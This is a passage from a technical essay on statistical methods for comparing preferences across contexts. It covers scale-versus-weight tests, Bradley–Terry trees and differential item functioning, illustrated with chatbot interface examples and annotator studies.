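| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in each context | 3 + 3 = 6 | −520 − 610 = −1,130 |
| Shared weights, with a free relative scale | 3 + 1 = 4 | −1,130.9 |
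| Shared weights and the same scale | 3 | −1,141.5 |

To fit the second model, the analyst multiplies all attribute differences in the narrow window by a trial value, such as 0.5, and estimates one set of weights from the pooled data. The analyst repeats this for many trial values and keeps the value that gives the highest log-likelihood.

The first test asks whether the weights are proportional. The statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood from the first model to the second:

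2 × (1,130.9 − 1,130) = 1.8

The models have six and four parameters, so there are 2 degrees of freedom. A statistic above 5.99 would be significant at the 5% level, and 1.8 is well below that (p = 0.41). The second test asks whether the scale is the same:

2 × (1,141.5 − 1,130.9) = 21.2

This test has 1 degree of freedom and a threshold of 3.84, so the difference is significant (p < 0.0001). The choices fit the same relative weights in both interfaces, but with different amounts of noise. An analyst who skipped the middle model would have got a statistic of 23 on 3 degrees of freedom and might have concluded that people want different things in the two interfaces.

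With K attributes, the separate models have 2K parameters in total and the shared model has K + 1, which leaves K − 1 degrees of freedom for the first test. With one attribute, there are none. The two percentages in the original case, 70% and 58% for the longer answer, therefore couldn't show whether noise or preference had changed, because a single number can always be rescaled to match another.

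If the company finds a position effect, it should give each context its own position constant in the first two models. Otherwise a habit of choosing the left answer in one interface could make the weights look different. This adds two parameters to each model, so the first test still has 2 degrees of freedom.

If the narrow-window weights were (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), the first statistic would typically be about 25, and the analyst should stop there, because it makes little sense to ask how much noisier the choices are when one weight has grown and the others have shrunk. The analyst could let the length weight differ and use accuracy and warmth to set the scale, which would imply that noise has doubled and length matters three times as much as before. Using length to set the scale would instead imply that the choices are less noisy and people care much less about accuracy and warmth. Both accounts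 fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to justify the choice of anchor, as with ratings.

*Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates the test on simulated choices between cancer treatments, in which 500 patients and 500 caregivers had the same weights but different amounts of noise. The test correctly found no significant difference in weights (statistic = 7.87, p > 0.1) and a significant difference in scale (statistic = 134.1, p < 0.001). However, one simulated dataset can't show how often the test would be correct.

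The same study also compares ratios of weights, in which the scale cancels. Dividing the weight on survival by the weight on cost gives the amount people would pay for a better chance of survival. But ratios can be very imprecise. The estimated difference between what patients and caregivers would pay for a ten-point improvement in survival was about $28,000, more than the most expensive treatment in the experiment ($20,000). The true difference was zero, and the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Analysts who report ratios should always give their confidence intervals.

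### Searching for differences with Bradley–Terry trees

The Swait–Louviere test compares contexts the analyst chose in advance. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2009) introduced Bradley–Terry trees, which search through facts about the people or the setting to find where preferences differ.

In their main example, 192 people aged 15 to 77 looked at photos of six contestants from a German television modelling competition and chose the more attractive contestant in each of the 15 possible pairs. The researchers also recorded each person's age and gender and asked three questions about the show.

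The method fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, then calculates how each person's choices depart from that model. If the model gives Barbara a 60% chance of being chosen over Anni, someone who chooses Barbara adds 0.4 to Barbara's total, and someone who chooses Anni subtracts 0.6 from it. Over the whole sample, these departures add up to zero for each contestant.

Next, the method puts people in order of age and adds up their departures from the youngest to the oldest. If age makes no difference, the running total wanders randomly around zero. If younger people like Barbara more than older people do, the total climbs at first and then falls back. The test statistic measures the largest such swing, taking all the contestants together. Its p-value allows for the fact that the swing could have peaked at any age. The method does something similar for each of the other variables:

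| Variable | Statistic | p (corrected for testing five variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32.36 | 0.0008 |
| Watched the latest season regularly | 19.84 | 0.007 |
| Gender | 17.09 | 0.02 |
| Knew the women or the show | 12.63 | 0.13 |
| Saw the final or knew who won | 6.76 | 0.75 |

Age has the smallest p-value, so the method divides the sample by age. It tries each possible cut-off, fits separate models to the people on either side, and keeps the cut-off with the best combined log-likelihood. Here, that cut-off was age 52. The method then repeats the procedure within each group until it finds no more significant differences or the groups become too small. It did not split the 30 people over 52 any further. It divided the younger people into 35 regular viewers and 127 others, then divided the others by gender.

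The regular viewers strongly preferred Hana. According to the model, they would choose her over Barbara, the winner of the show, 67% of the time. Strobl and colleagues suggest that viewers may have been responding to the contestants' personalities. If so, the viewers were partly answering a different question from everyone else, although the researchers had asked them all about attractiveness. The tree can locate a difference like this but can't show whether it comes from people's taste or from how they understood the question.

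To apply the method to its interfaces, the company would add the interface to the list of variables, along with age, device and anything else that might matter. Unlike a single test, the tree can find combinations of variables. It might split first by age and then by interface only among older people, which would suggest that the narrow window affects only them. The procedure treats people as independent, so it is simplest to use when each person sees only one interface.

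A split in the tree may separate two groups that differ only in how carefully they choose, not in what they prefer. This is because the tree compares the options' scores, and noise shrinks scores just as it shrinks weights. The analyst can check whether preferences differ by running the Swait–Louviere test on the groups. With six options, each group has five free scores, since only differences count, so the test has 4 degrees of freedom. It is best run on new data, because the tree has already picked out the groups that looked most different.

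Strobl and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level for very large samples, to keep the tree from growing too complicated, and larger minimum groups when there are many options. Their own minimum was five people. In a second example, 303 business students in Vienna chose between universities for a semester abroad. One group consisted of eight students who spoke good Italian and Spanish. They preferred Barcelona to London by about two to one, but eight students are too few for a reliable estimate.

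Stockholm was unpopular throughout the student sample, probably because most students believed that the lectures there were in Swedish, when they were actually in English. The low ranking was stable across groups, so comparing groups could not have revealed that it rested on a mistake.

### Attributes the analyst left out

Both methods can give misleading results if people care about something that the analyst hasn't measured. Suppose people like bullet points, with a weight of 0.5, and the model leaves them out. In the wide-screen pairs, each extra point of length comes with an average of 0.4 more points of bullet use, so the estimated length weight is about 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. In the narrow window, the company uses pairs where length and bullet use are unrelated, and the estimate stays near 0.6. This makes it look as if people care less about length in the narrow window, when only the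 pairs have changed. Using the same pairs in both contexts largely prevents this.

Using the same pairs doesn't prevent the opposite mistake, where a real difference looks like noise. Suppose people care a lot about humour in the narrow window but ignore it on the wide screen. If humour is unrelated to the measured attributes, it makes choices in the narrow window harder to predict and shrinks all the estimated weights by about the same proportion. The weights would roughly halve if differences in humour typically moved the log-odds by about 3 either way. The Swait–Louviere test would then show equal relative weights and more noise, even though people in the narrow window were also choosing based on humour. "Noise" in these models means everything the listed attributes don't explain, so it is worth asking people for their reasons before attributing a drop in the scale to carelessness.

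### People who differ in how noisily they choose

People also differ in how consistently they choose. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, examined a survey of 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations, who chose the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. The test did not reject proportional weights across the two kinds of choice (6.39 on 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.27), and the "least important" choices were noisier, with a relative scale of 0.37. But when the researchers allowed the amount of noise to differ between groups of people, only about a quarter of the sample seemed to distinguish systematically between most of the reasons. The rest agreed in rejecting one reason and otherwise chose almost at random.

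This matters for comparisons between contexts because consistent people have more influence on the average weights. Suppose half of the company's users care only about accuracy and the other half only about length, each with a weight of 1.2. A single model fitted to everyone would estimate a weight of roughly 0.6 for each attribute. If the narrow window makes choices twice as noisy only for the users who care about length, the estimated weight on length falls to roughly 0.3, while the weight on accuracy stays at roughly 0.6. The weights are no longer proportional to those on the wide screen, so with enough data the first test would fail, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

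Some models give each person their own scale. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of the Bradley–Terry model that multiply the difference between two scores by the annotator's precision, so inconsistent annotators have less influence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), the scale depends on information about the person giving feedback, and the researchers interpret the scale as that person's rationality or expertise. An analyst could make the scale depend on the interface too.

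These models assume that everyone agrees about which answer is better and that people differ only in how reliably they pick it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) used a choice experiment to test a weaker assumption, that people agree on the direction of each preference but may differ in its strength in any pattern. The data were clearly inconsistent with even this weaker assumption.

Modelling differences in weights and in noise together is harder. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* does both, partly in response to researchers who argued that much of the apparent variation in what people want is really variation in noise. Davis and colleagues cite a warning by Hess and Rose that the two may still be impossible to tell apart. According to a result quoted in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices alone also cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and rankings of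 three or more responses are necessary.

Assuming the wrong shape for the noise could complicate the comparison, but this is less serious for pairs. In simulations for *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024), this mistake sometimes made people with identical weights seem to differ, but only when they chose among more than five options. With two options, any skew that their noise shares cancels out.

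### Too few informative choices

Passing the first test may only mean that the data were too limited to reveal a difference in weights. If the narrow-window weights were (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), the difference would reverse which answer most people prefer in some pairs. But if the company had 100 choices per interface instead of about 900, the test would miss that difference about seven times in ten.

A large number of choices doesn't help much if one context is very noisy. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups that each made 5,000 choices between options with four attributes. The first group cared about all four, while the second ignored two of them and chose more noisily. The test detected no difference (p = 0.9995). The second group's estimates for the two irrelevant attributes, 0.03 and −0.04, were small chance values that matched the first group's 0.12 and −0.12 after rescaling.

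People who choose completely at random can also pass. Davis and colleagues used a survey of 318 people about environmental projects and separated out 68 who seemed to have answered randomly. The two groups still passed the test for proportional weights (test statistic 8.34 on 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.08), because a scale close to zero shrinks any weights to almost zero, and weights near zero fit random choices well.

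The remedy is to check first that the fitted model predicts the choices in each context better than chance. For the company's 930 choices in the narrow window, a model that gives each option a 50% chance has a log-likelihood of −645. The fitted model's log-likelihood is −610, which is a clear improvement (likelihood-ratio statistic of about 69 on 3 degrees of freedom). The choices of the 68 people in the survey would have failed this check (p = 0.14).

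Davis and colleagues also recommend reporting the rescaled weights for every group. Software usually sets the scale to 1 in one group and prints only that group's weights, so a reader may see four significant weights and not realise that two of them are indistinguishable from zero in the other group.

All these p-values assume that the choices are independent. If the same people made many of them, the analyst can resample people, keeping each person's choices together, to measure how much the estimates vary.

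### Choices that no single ranking can describe

A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, so its predictions always follow a ranking, but real choices may not. Suppose that in the narrow window people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. This can happen if a different attribute stands out in each pair. The model fits these choices best when all three answers have the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. The Swait–Louviere test would then give proportional scores and a scale of zero, and the analyst would conclude that people were choosing at random even though their choices followed a repeatable pattern.

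The analyst should therefore check for such patterns within each context before comparing contexts. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for cycles, including versions for data where people compared only a few of the possible pairs. They found substantial cycles in several real datasets.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter condition in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A should beat C at least 70% of the time. They asked seven language models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a self-driving car might sacrifice. The models broke the condition more often than sampling error could explain, even within a single prompt wording and order of options. For example, GPT-OSS 20B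 chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain this as a mixture of several consistent rankings, with each choice drawn from one of them. A violation of their condition doesn't prove that there is a mixture, because the condition assumes the same noise in every pair, and a single ranking can also violate it if some pairs are easier to compare than others. However, the mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and it did best on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

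They also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about the same car dilemmas. A ranking that favors children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the choices, one that favors doctors and executives over them accounted for 26%, and a third accounted for the remaining 15%. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for these rankings. Since the choices came from many people, the rankings may well represent different groups.

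If the two contexts have different mixes of people, their average weights can differ even when nobody's preferences have changed. For example, if more people of the second kind used the narrow window, the average weights there would move towards protecting executives, and the first test could fail. Random assignment guards against this, unless one kind of person is more likely to drop out of one interface.

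## Finding the items that work differently with DIF analysis

A change of context may affect only one or two items. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis looks for them by testing each item in turn. It compares people in different contexts who answered the other items alike, and checks whether they also answered that item alike.

Suppose the company asks people to choose between a cautious and a direct answer to each of ten questions. Half of the people are simply told to pick the answer they prefer. The other half get the same instruction after a warning that chatbots make mistakes, for example about medicines. One question is about taking two painkillers together, and the cautious answer recommends asking a pharmacist. Without the warning, 50% of people choose that answer, and with it 63% do. The warning may have made people value caution more in general, or its mention of medicines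 may have affected their choice on this question in particular.

### Matching people on their other answers

The analyst counts how many cautious answers each person chose and compares only people with similar counts. Here are the choices on the painkiller pair, with 100 people per framing in each of three strata:

| Cautious choices overall | Chose caution, plain instruction | Chose caution, with warning |
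|---|---|---|
| Few | 20 | 33 |
| Some | 50 | 67 |
| Many | 80 | 89 |

The warning goes with more caution in every stratum, even though the people being compared chose caution about equally often overall. To combine the strata, analysts often use the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. It comes from medical statistics, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss its use on test questions. In each stratum, the analyst multiplies the number who chose caution with the plain instruction by the number who chose directness with the warning, and divides by the stratum's total. The analyst then does the same for the opposite combination, adds up each set of results and divides one sum by the other:

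common odds ratio = (6.70 + 8.25 + 4.40) / (13.20 + 16.75 + 8.90) = 19.35 / 38.85 = 0.50

So among people who otherwise choose alike, the odds of choosing caution on this pair are half as high with the plain instruction as with the warning (p = 0.0004).

*DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, uses Mantel–Haenszel to detect DIF and a second procedure, standardisation, to describe it. Standardisation averages the gaps in percentage points. Here the gaps are 13, 17 and 9, so the average is 13.

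A large raw gap can disappear after matching. Suppose the company compares 300 people who use its chatbot at home with 300 who use it in a hospital, on a pair of answers about reheating leftovers. Of the home users, 35% choose the cautious answer, compared with 65% of the hospital users.

| Cautious choices overall | Chose caution at home | Chose caution in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 36 of 180 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
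| Some | 45 of 90 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Many | 24 of 30 (80%) | 144 of 180 (80%) |
| Everyone | 105 of 300 (35%) | 195 of 300 (65%) |

The common odds ratio is exactly 1, so this pair shows no DIF. The raw 30-point gap arises because the hospital has many more people who choose caution on everything. If the other pairs measure caution equally well in both places, the groups really differ in how much they value it.

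The matching is only approximate, so ETS's *A DIF Primer* (2003) defines DIF as a difference between people of "approximately equal" knowledge and skill. Wide strata make the matching less exact. Hospital users in the top stratum may value caution more than home users in it, and that difference would look like DIF. *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined* describes "thin" matching, which uses a separate stratum for every possible score. Thin matching is better when there are enough people to fill the strata.

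The count normally includes the item under test, because leaving it out causes a bias when the groups differ. If a hospital user and someone from the other group both chose caution on five of the other nine pairs, the hospital user probably values caution a little more, since hospital users do on average, and so is more likely to choose it on the tenth. Including the tenth pair in the count removes this bias exactly if all the items have the same loading.

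### Grading the size of the gap

ETS converts the common odds ratio to an index that is symmetric around zero:

index = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio)

The painkiller pair's odds ratio is 0.498 before rounding, so its index is 1.64. The positive sign means that people choose caution more often with the warning. ETS then sorts items into three categories:

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| A (negligible) | The index is smaller than 1 in absolute size, or not significantly different from 0 |
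| B (moderate) | Everything between A and C |
| C (large) | The index is at least 1.5 in absolute size, and significantly greater than 1 |

An index of 1 would move an even split to about 60–40, and an index of 1.5 would move it to about 65–35.

The painkiller pair's value of 1.64 is large enough for C. Its standard error is 0.45, so it is 3.6 standard errors from 0, which rules out A. But the pair stays in B because its value is only (1.64 − 1) / 0.45 = 1.4 standard errors above 1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645. With the same percentages and about 815 people instead of 600, the pair would have reached C.

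B can therefore mean either a moderate gap or a large gap with too little data. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. This is partly because an item whose true index is exactly 1.5 will get an estimate below 1.5 about half the time, however many people answer. If the painkiller pair's true index is 1.64, a sample of 600 would put it in C only about 40% of the time. Reporting the index with its 95% interval, here 0.75 to 2.52, is more informative than reporting the category alone.

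DIF analysis can also flag pairs that have no DIF. With 600 people, each such pair has a nearly 3% chance of landing in B or C, so an analysis of ten would flag at least one about a quarter of the time. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* similarly warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be errors.

### Removing flagged items from the matching score

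The method has a weakness if the warning affects several pairs, because those pairs are also part of the matching score. They raise the counts of people who saw the warning, so the analyst ends up matching them with people who value caution more. An item's apparent shift is then roughly its own shift minus the average shift of the other items. Suppose the warning shifts some of the ten pairs by 1.64 each and leaves the rest alone:

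| Pairs that really shift | Their apparent index | Apparent index of the unaffected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.64 | −0.18 |
| 3 of 10 | 1.28 | −0.55 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.91 | −0.91 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | – |

The usual remedy is purification:

1. Test every item, using the full score for matching.
2. Remove the flagged items from the score.
3. Match people again on the new score and retest every item, including the removed ones. While testing a removed item, add it back to the score.
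4. Repeat until two rounds flag the same items.

Purification works well when three pairs shift. Given enough data, the first round flags those three, and after they are removed from the score, their index rises to the correct 1.64 while the others fall to 0. When five pairs shift, no index reaches 1, so every pair is classified as A and purification never starts. When eight shift, the first round flags the two unaffected pairs, so purification leaves only shifted pairs in the score.

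Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction, but can reduce it when DIF is balanced across directions. Balanced shifts already cancel out in the matching score, so removing items only makes the score less reliable. Zwick recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown.

### Logistic regression and item-response methods

Mantel–Haenszel is good at finding uniform DIF, where the gap in log-odds is about the same for everyone, but it can completely miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose that on another pair, 20, 50 and 80 people in the three strata choose caution with the plain instruction, and 35, 50 and 65 do with the warning. The warning raises caution among people who rarely choose it and lowers it among people who often do. These effects cancel, so the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

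Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The analyst fits

log-odds of choosing caution = c0 + c1 × score + c2 × context + c3 × score × context

where the context is 0 for the plain instruction and 1 for the warning. The analyst starts with only the score, then adds the context, then adds the product of the two. A significant improvement when the context enters indicates uniform DIF, and a significant improvement when the product enters indicates non-uniform DIF. If the strata have scores of −1, 0 and 1, the painkiller pair has a c2 of about 0.70 and a c3 of about 0.01, so its DIF is uniform. For the pair with the crossing pattern, c2 is 0 and c3 is −0.77, and adding the product improves the fit significantly (chi-square of 11.4 on 1 degree of freedom, p = 0.0007).

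Item-response methods replace the count with an estimate of the latent variable. For each item, the model is

log-odds of choosing caution = loading × (latent value − difficulty)

An item's difficulty is the latent value at which someone is equally likely to choose either answer. The intercept equals minus the loading times the difficulty, so the two contain the same information. The analyst can estimate the items' parameters separately in each context, put them on one scale and test whether they match. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses this approach to compare students by gender and race, and reports the differences in difficulty in log-odds and on the ETS scale.

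Derek Briggs applied all three kinds of method to a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 girls and 745 boys, in a tutorial written with the AI system Claude Code. Mantel–Haenszel found significant gaps on eight items, but only three had an index above 1. An item-response method that combines logistic regression with purification flagged those three and two more, including item 26. The DIF on item 26 was non-uniform (p = 0.0001), so Mantel–Haenszel had rated it negligible (index of −0.23, p = 0.51).

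Accounting for the five items changed the average gap between boys and girls more than it changed individual students' scores. The boys' lead fell by more than a third, from 0.14 to 0.09 standard deviations. The typical student's estimate moved by only 0.02, far less than its standard error of 0.38, but the gap shrank because estimates tended to go up for girls and down for boys. A company might similarly find that DIF hardly matters for personalising its chatbot but accounts for much of the apparent difference between two interfaces.

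| Method | Use it when |
|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Each item has two possible answers, everyone answered the same items, and a constant shift is the main concern |
| Logistic regression | The gap may depend on how much people value caution, or the analyst wants to adjust for other variables |
| Item-response model | Items differ a lot in their loadings, people answered different but overlapping sets of items, or the analyst wants corrected latent values, and the sample is large |

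There are versions of all three for ratings. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo, 1997) evaluates several measures for items with more than two score categories. One of them, the standardised mean difference, averages the gap in rating points between matched people.

### When the same people answer in both contexts

The standard versions of these tests assume that different people answer in each context. If the same 300 people answer with and without the warning, their two sets of answers are related, so the usual standard errors are wrong.

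A simple alternative is to count the people who switch their choice between contexts. Suppose that on the painkiller pair, 78 people choose caution only with the warning and 39 choose it only with the plain instruction. The ratio of these counts, 78 / 39 = 2.0, is a within-person odds ratio. It matches the earlier result of 0.50, which is its inverse, and is about as precise even though the company needed only half as many people.

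The analyst can't distinguish DIF from a general change in how much people value caution from one pair's switches, so they also need the ratio of switches towards caution to switches away from it on the other pairs. If that ratio is 1, the whole shift is specific to the painkiller pair. If it is 1.5, the general change accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the painkiller pair's ratio of 2.0, and only a factor of about 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33 is specific to that pair.

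A regression with a separate term for each person can estimate these quantities together, and resampling people gives the standard errors.

### A shift common to every item

The main limitation of DIF analysis is that it can't detect a bias that affects every item equally, as the last row of the purification table shows. Suppose the warning pushes people towards caution by the same amount on all ten pairs, without changing what they want. Their counts tend to rise, so the analyst matches them with people who didn't see the warning but value caution more than they do. Matched people then answer every pair alike, and the index is 0 for all ten. The analyst concludes that the items work equally well in both contexts and that people value caution more after the warning, but the whole shift is an artifact.

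More data won't help, since a common shift and a change in the latent variable predict the same answers. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, work out what this means for single items, using the Rasch model, in which every item has the same loading:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, so it is meaningless to say that an item has a difficulty of 2, but it is meaningful to say that it is 2 units harder than another item. This is true separately in each group, so the only thing analysts can compare between groups is how far apart the items are:

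(difficulty of item i − difficulty of item j) in one group − the same difference in the other group

In Bechger and Maris (2014), *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, the conclusion is that DIF is a property of pairs of items, since the data do not determine the difficulty of any single item. ("Pair" here means two test questions. For the company, it would mean two of its ten choices.)

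Bechger and colleagues illustrate this with an invented arithmetic test for primary and secondary pupils:

| Question | Difficulty, primary | Difficulty, secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0 | 1 |
| Order of operations | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fractions | 1 | 0.5 |

The order-of-operations and fractions questions are 0.5 apart in both groups, but the position of subtraction relative to them differs by 1.5 between the groups. Subtraction has DIF if the analyst uses the other two questions as anchors, and those two have DIF if the analyst uses subtraction as the anchor. The first choice has more anchor items, but content experts might argue for the second because subtraction is the only question that all the pupils should find easy. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with a fixed pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass in one and about 10% in the other.

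The same thing can happen with real data when only the medium changes. Bechger and colleagues took 15 items from an intelligence test that 424 twelve-year-olds had answered on a computer and 572 on paper. The items looked the same in both versions, but their relative difficulties differed significantly (p < 0.0001). The items seemed to form three clusters, of seven, five and three items, and the differences in difficulty between items in the same cluster stayed roughly constant across versions. A standard analysis with purification flagged a set of "DIF items", but many of those had kept the same difficulties relative to one another, so some of them could have served as anchors instead. The researchers attribute the differences to the presentation, but they do not report assigning children to the versions at random, so differences between the two samples could also have contributed.

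A similar problem affects loadings. If the warning halves every loading, the data look the same as they would if the loadings had not changed and people had become more alike in how much they value caution.

If people are randomly assigned to contexts and the context can't change what they want, any shift shared across items must be an artifact. The second condition is doubtful for the warning, because learning that chatbots make mistakes is a good reason to want more caution.

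### Choosing anchors

Each method for choosing anchors replaces the missing information with an assumption:

| Anchor | Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| All the other items | Their shifts are zero or cancel out | Sound items seem to shift the opposite way |
| Items left after purification | Most items work alike in both contexts | Purification can remove the sound items |
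| One reference item | That item works alike in both contexts | Its shift, with the sign reversed, enters every other item's result |
| The largest cluster of items with constant relative positions | The largest cluster is unaffected | An artifact shared by that cluster looks like a real difference |
| Items chosen in advance for their content | Whoever chose them understood the context's effects | The estimate of what people want includes part of the artifact |

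Bechger and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing each item with all the others as anchors. When several items have DIF, both hypotheses that this test compares are false, and the analysis tends to flag every item. They also object to hiding the choice of anchors inside the software. For example, if the rule for choosing anchors assumes that DIF items are a minority, the same item can have DIF in one questionnaire and serve as an anchor in another, depending on the other items. They ask analysts to state the rule so that readers can decide whether they agree with it.

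For preference data, content is often the best guide for choosing anchors, because the company knows what it changed. To compare the wide and narrow interfaces, it could use pairs of answers short enough to fit on both screens. For the warning about medicines, it could use pairs about subjects far from health. The company should choose the anchors before looking at the results. Even then, if the warning makes people pick the cautious answer on every subject, perhaps because they think the company wants them to, it would affect the anchors too.

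Sometimes no single anchor is right. Bechger and colleagues interpret the clusters as measuring different abilities whose relationship differs between the groups. The painkiller pair might belong to a cluster about caution with health, and pairs about investing to a cluster about caution with money. If the warning makes people want more caution only with health, the health pairs will show DIF against an anchor of money pairs, even though the preference really did change. Bechger and colleagues would keep both clusters and report a separate comparison for each.

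### Items that people answer relative to those around them

An item can also show DIF because people judge it against the standards of their own group. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *Different Kinds of DIF*, imagine a psychologist who has no ruler and measures height with a questionnaire. One item is "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman who is 5.8 feet tall imagines a women's team and says yes, while a man of the same height imagines a men's team and says no. The item has DIF for height, but it works equally well for both sexes as a measure of how tall someone is for their sex. Borsboom and colleagues call this relative measurement, whereas an item about reaching the top shelf of a library measures absolute height.

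If the groups differ in their average or spread, no item can be both absolutely and relatively invariant. To test for relative invariance, the analyst runs the same logistic regression but replaces each person's score with the number of standard deviations it is above or below their group's average. The score must come from items that measure the trait absolutely.

Something similar could happen at the company. Hospital users may judge whether an answer is "careful enough" by hospital standards, while home users compare it with ordinary conversation. The two groups could then give the same average rating even though hospital users want much more caution. DIF analysis would flag the item, but its ratings could still show which hospital users want more caution than their colleagues.

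Borsboom and colleagues tried the method on a 16-item questionnaire about impulsivity, answered by 157 male and 279 female psychology students. Women gave a larger share of impulsive answers than men on nine items and nearly the same share on the other seven. The researchers treated the nine as absolute measures and concluded from them that the women were more impulsive. They found that the other seven looked like relative measures.

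But Borsboom and colleagues selected the nine items by looking at the same answers. An analyst who used the seven items as anchors would conclude that men and women were equally impulsive and that the nine had DIF. The content of the items doesn't show which set has DIF, since Borsboom and colleagues could see no obvious reason why people would compare themselves with their own sex when answering the seven. They suggest an experiment in which some people are told to compare themselves with a fixed group, some are told to compare themselves with their own group, and some receive no instruction.

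### DIF studies of annotators

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied these methods to the ten-item hate-speech ratings that Kennedy and colleagues had collected. They knew of no earlier study that had used the methods to examine annotators in a large machine-learning dataset. They tested the raters instead of the items, a variant called differential rater functioning, to see whether annotators become more or less severe depending on which group a comment targets.

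They first fitted separate models to 19,686 annotations of comments about Black people and 7,333 annotations of comments about white people, keeping the difficulties of the ten items the same in both. This treats all ten items as anchors. For each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment, they calculated

lean = severity towards comments about white people − severity towards comments about Black people

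A positive lean means that the annotator sees hate more readily in comments about Black people. The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators (p = 0.0001). Sachdeva and colleagues convert these leans to odds. Black annotators' odds of giving the next higher hate rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people instead of white people, and white annotators' odds were 0.97 times as high.

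Those two figures need some caution because of common shifts. The two sets contain different comments, so adding a constant to every comment's hatefulness and every annotator's severity in one set would change no prediction. We can't tell from the data where a lean of zero lies, only that the groups' medians are 0.38 apart. As a rough comparison, that is 0.9 on the ETS scale, just under the threshold for category B.

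Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly by income or education. Liberals leaned more than conservatives towards seeing hate in comments about Black people. These characteristics were only weakly correlated with being Black, so race probably doesn't explain the other differences.

The researchers then tried two other models. The first gave each annotator a separate adjustment for each target group. These adjustments correlated well with the leans (0.77), although most were not individually significant. The second estimated an adjustment for every combination of eight annotator groups and eight target groups. Most groups rated comments about their own group as more hateful, and the effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx annotators, despite plenty of data.

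Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias, because there is no agreed true rating to compare annotators' ratings with. They think people who belong to a targeted group may recognise hostility that others miss, and would prefer to help annotators from the majority group become more sensitive. But their statistics fit equally well with annotators overreacting to comments about their own group. The researchers also relied on annotators to identify each comment's target, and annotators agreed only moderately on the targets.

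A newer analysis of the same collection suggests that the differences are small compared with what annotators share. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) examined 44,813 annotations of comments about people of colour and tested whether the same language predicted hate ratings from white annotators and from annotators of colour. The difference was highly statistically significant but explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern and the groups' average difference. They treated the annotations as independent although many came from the same people, so the significance is probably overstated.

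Some later studies of safety ratings come close to DIF analysis. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares men's and women's ratings of harmful images within strata of age, ethnicity and topic. It doesn't match people on their other ratings, so it can't separate women finding all the images more harmful from women reacting to one kind of image. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) examines how strongly different demographic groups' ratings respond to the severity of a violation. One of its measures, the item-response equivalent of a loading, judges each group against the ratings of everyone outside it. This is closer to a test for non-uniform DIF, but it evaluates groups of raters and doesn't look for individual items that work differently.

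*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for changes in the raters' own state, which developers usually treat as noise around a fixed preference. Other researchers have applied DIF-type tests to language models acting as raters, but there seems to be no published DIF analysis of the response pairs that people compare to train reward models. Most preference datasets would not allow one, because annotators rarely judge the same pairs, so there is no common score to match them on. A developer could fix this by giving every annotator the same ten or so pairs alongside their other work.

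## Preferences inferred from actions rather than answers

People also show what they want through their actions, such as which video they watch or which road they take. Companies can collect this data without asking anyone questions. But nobody designed the options to be comparable, and what people choose also depends on which options they noticed and how much effort each one took.

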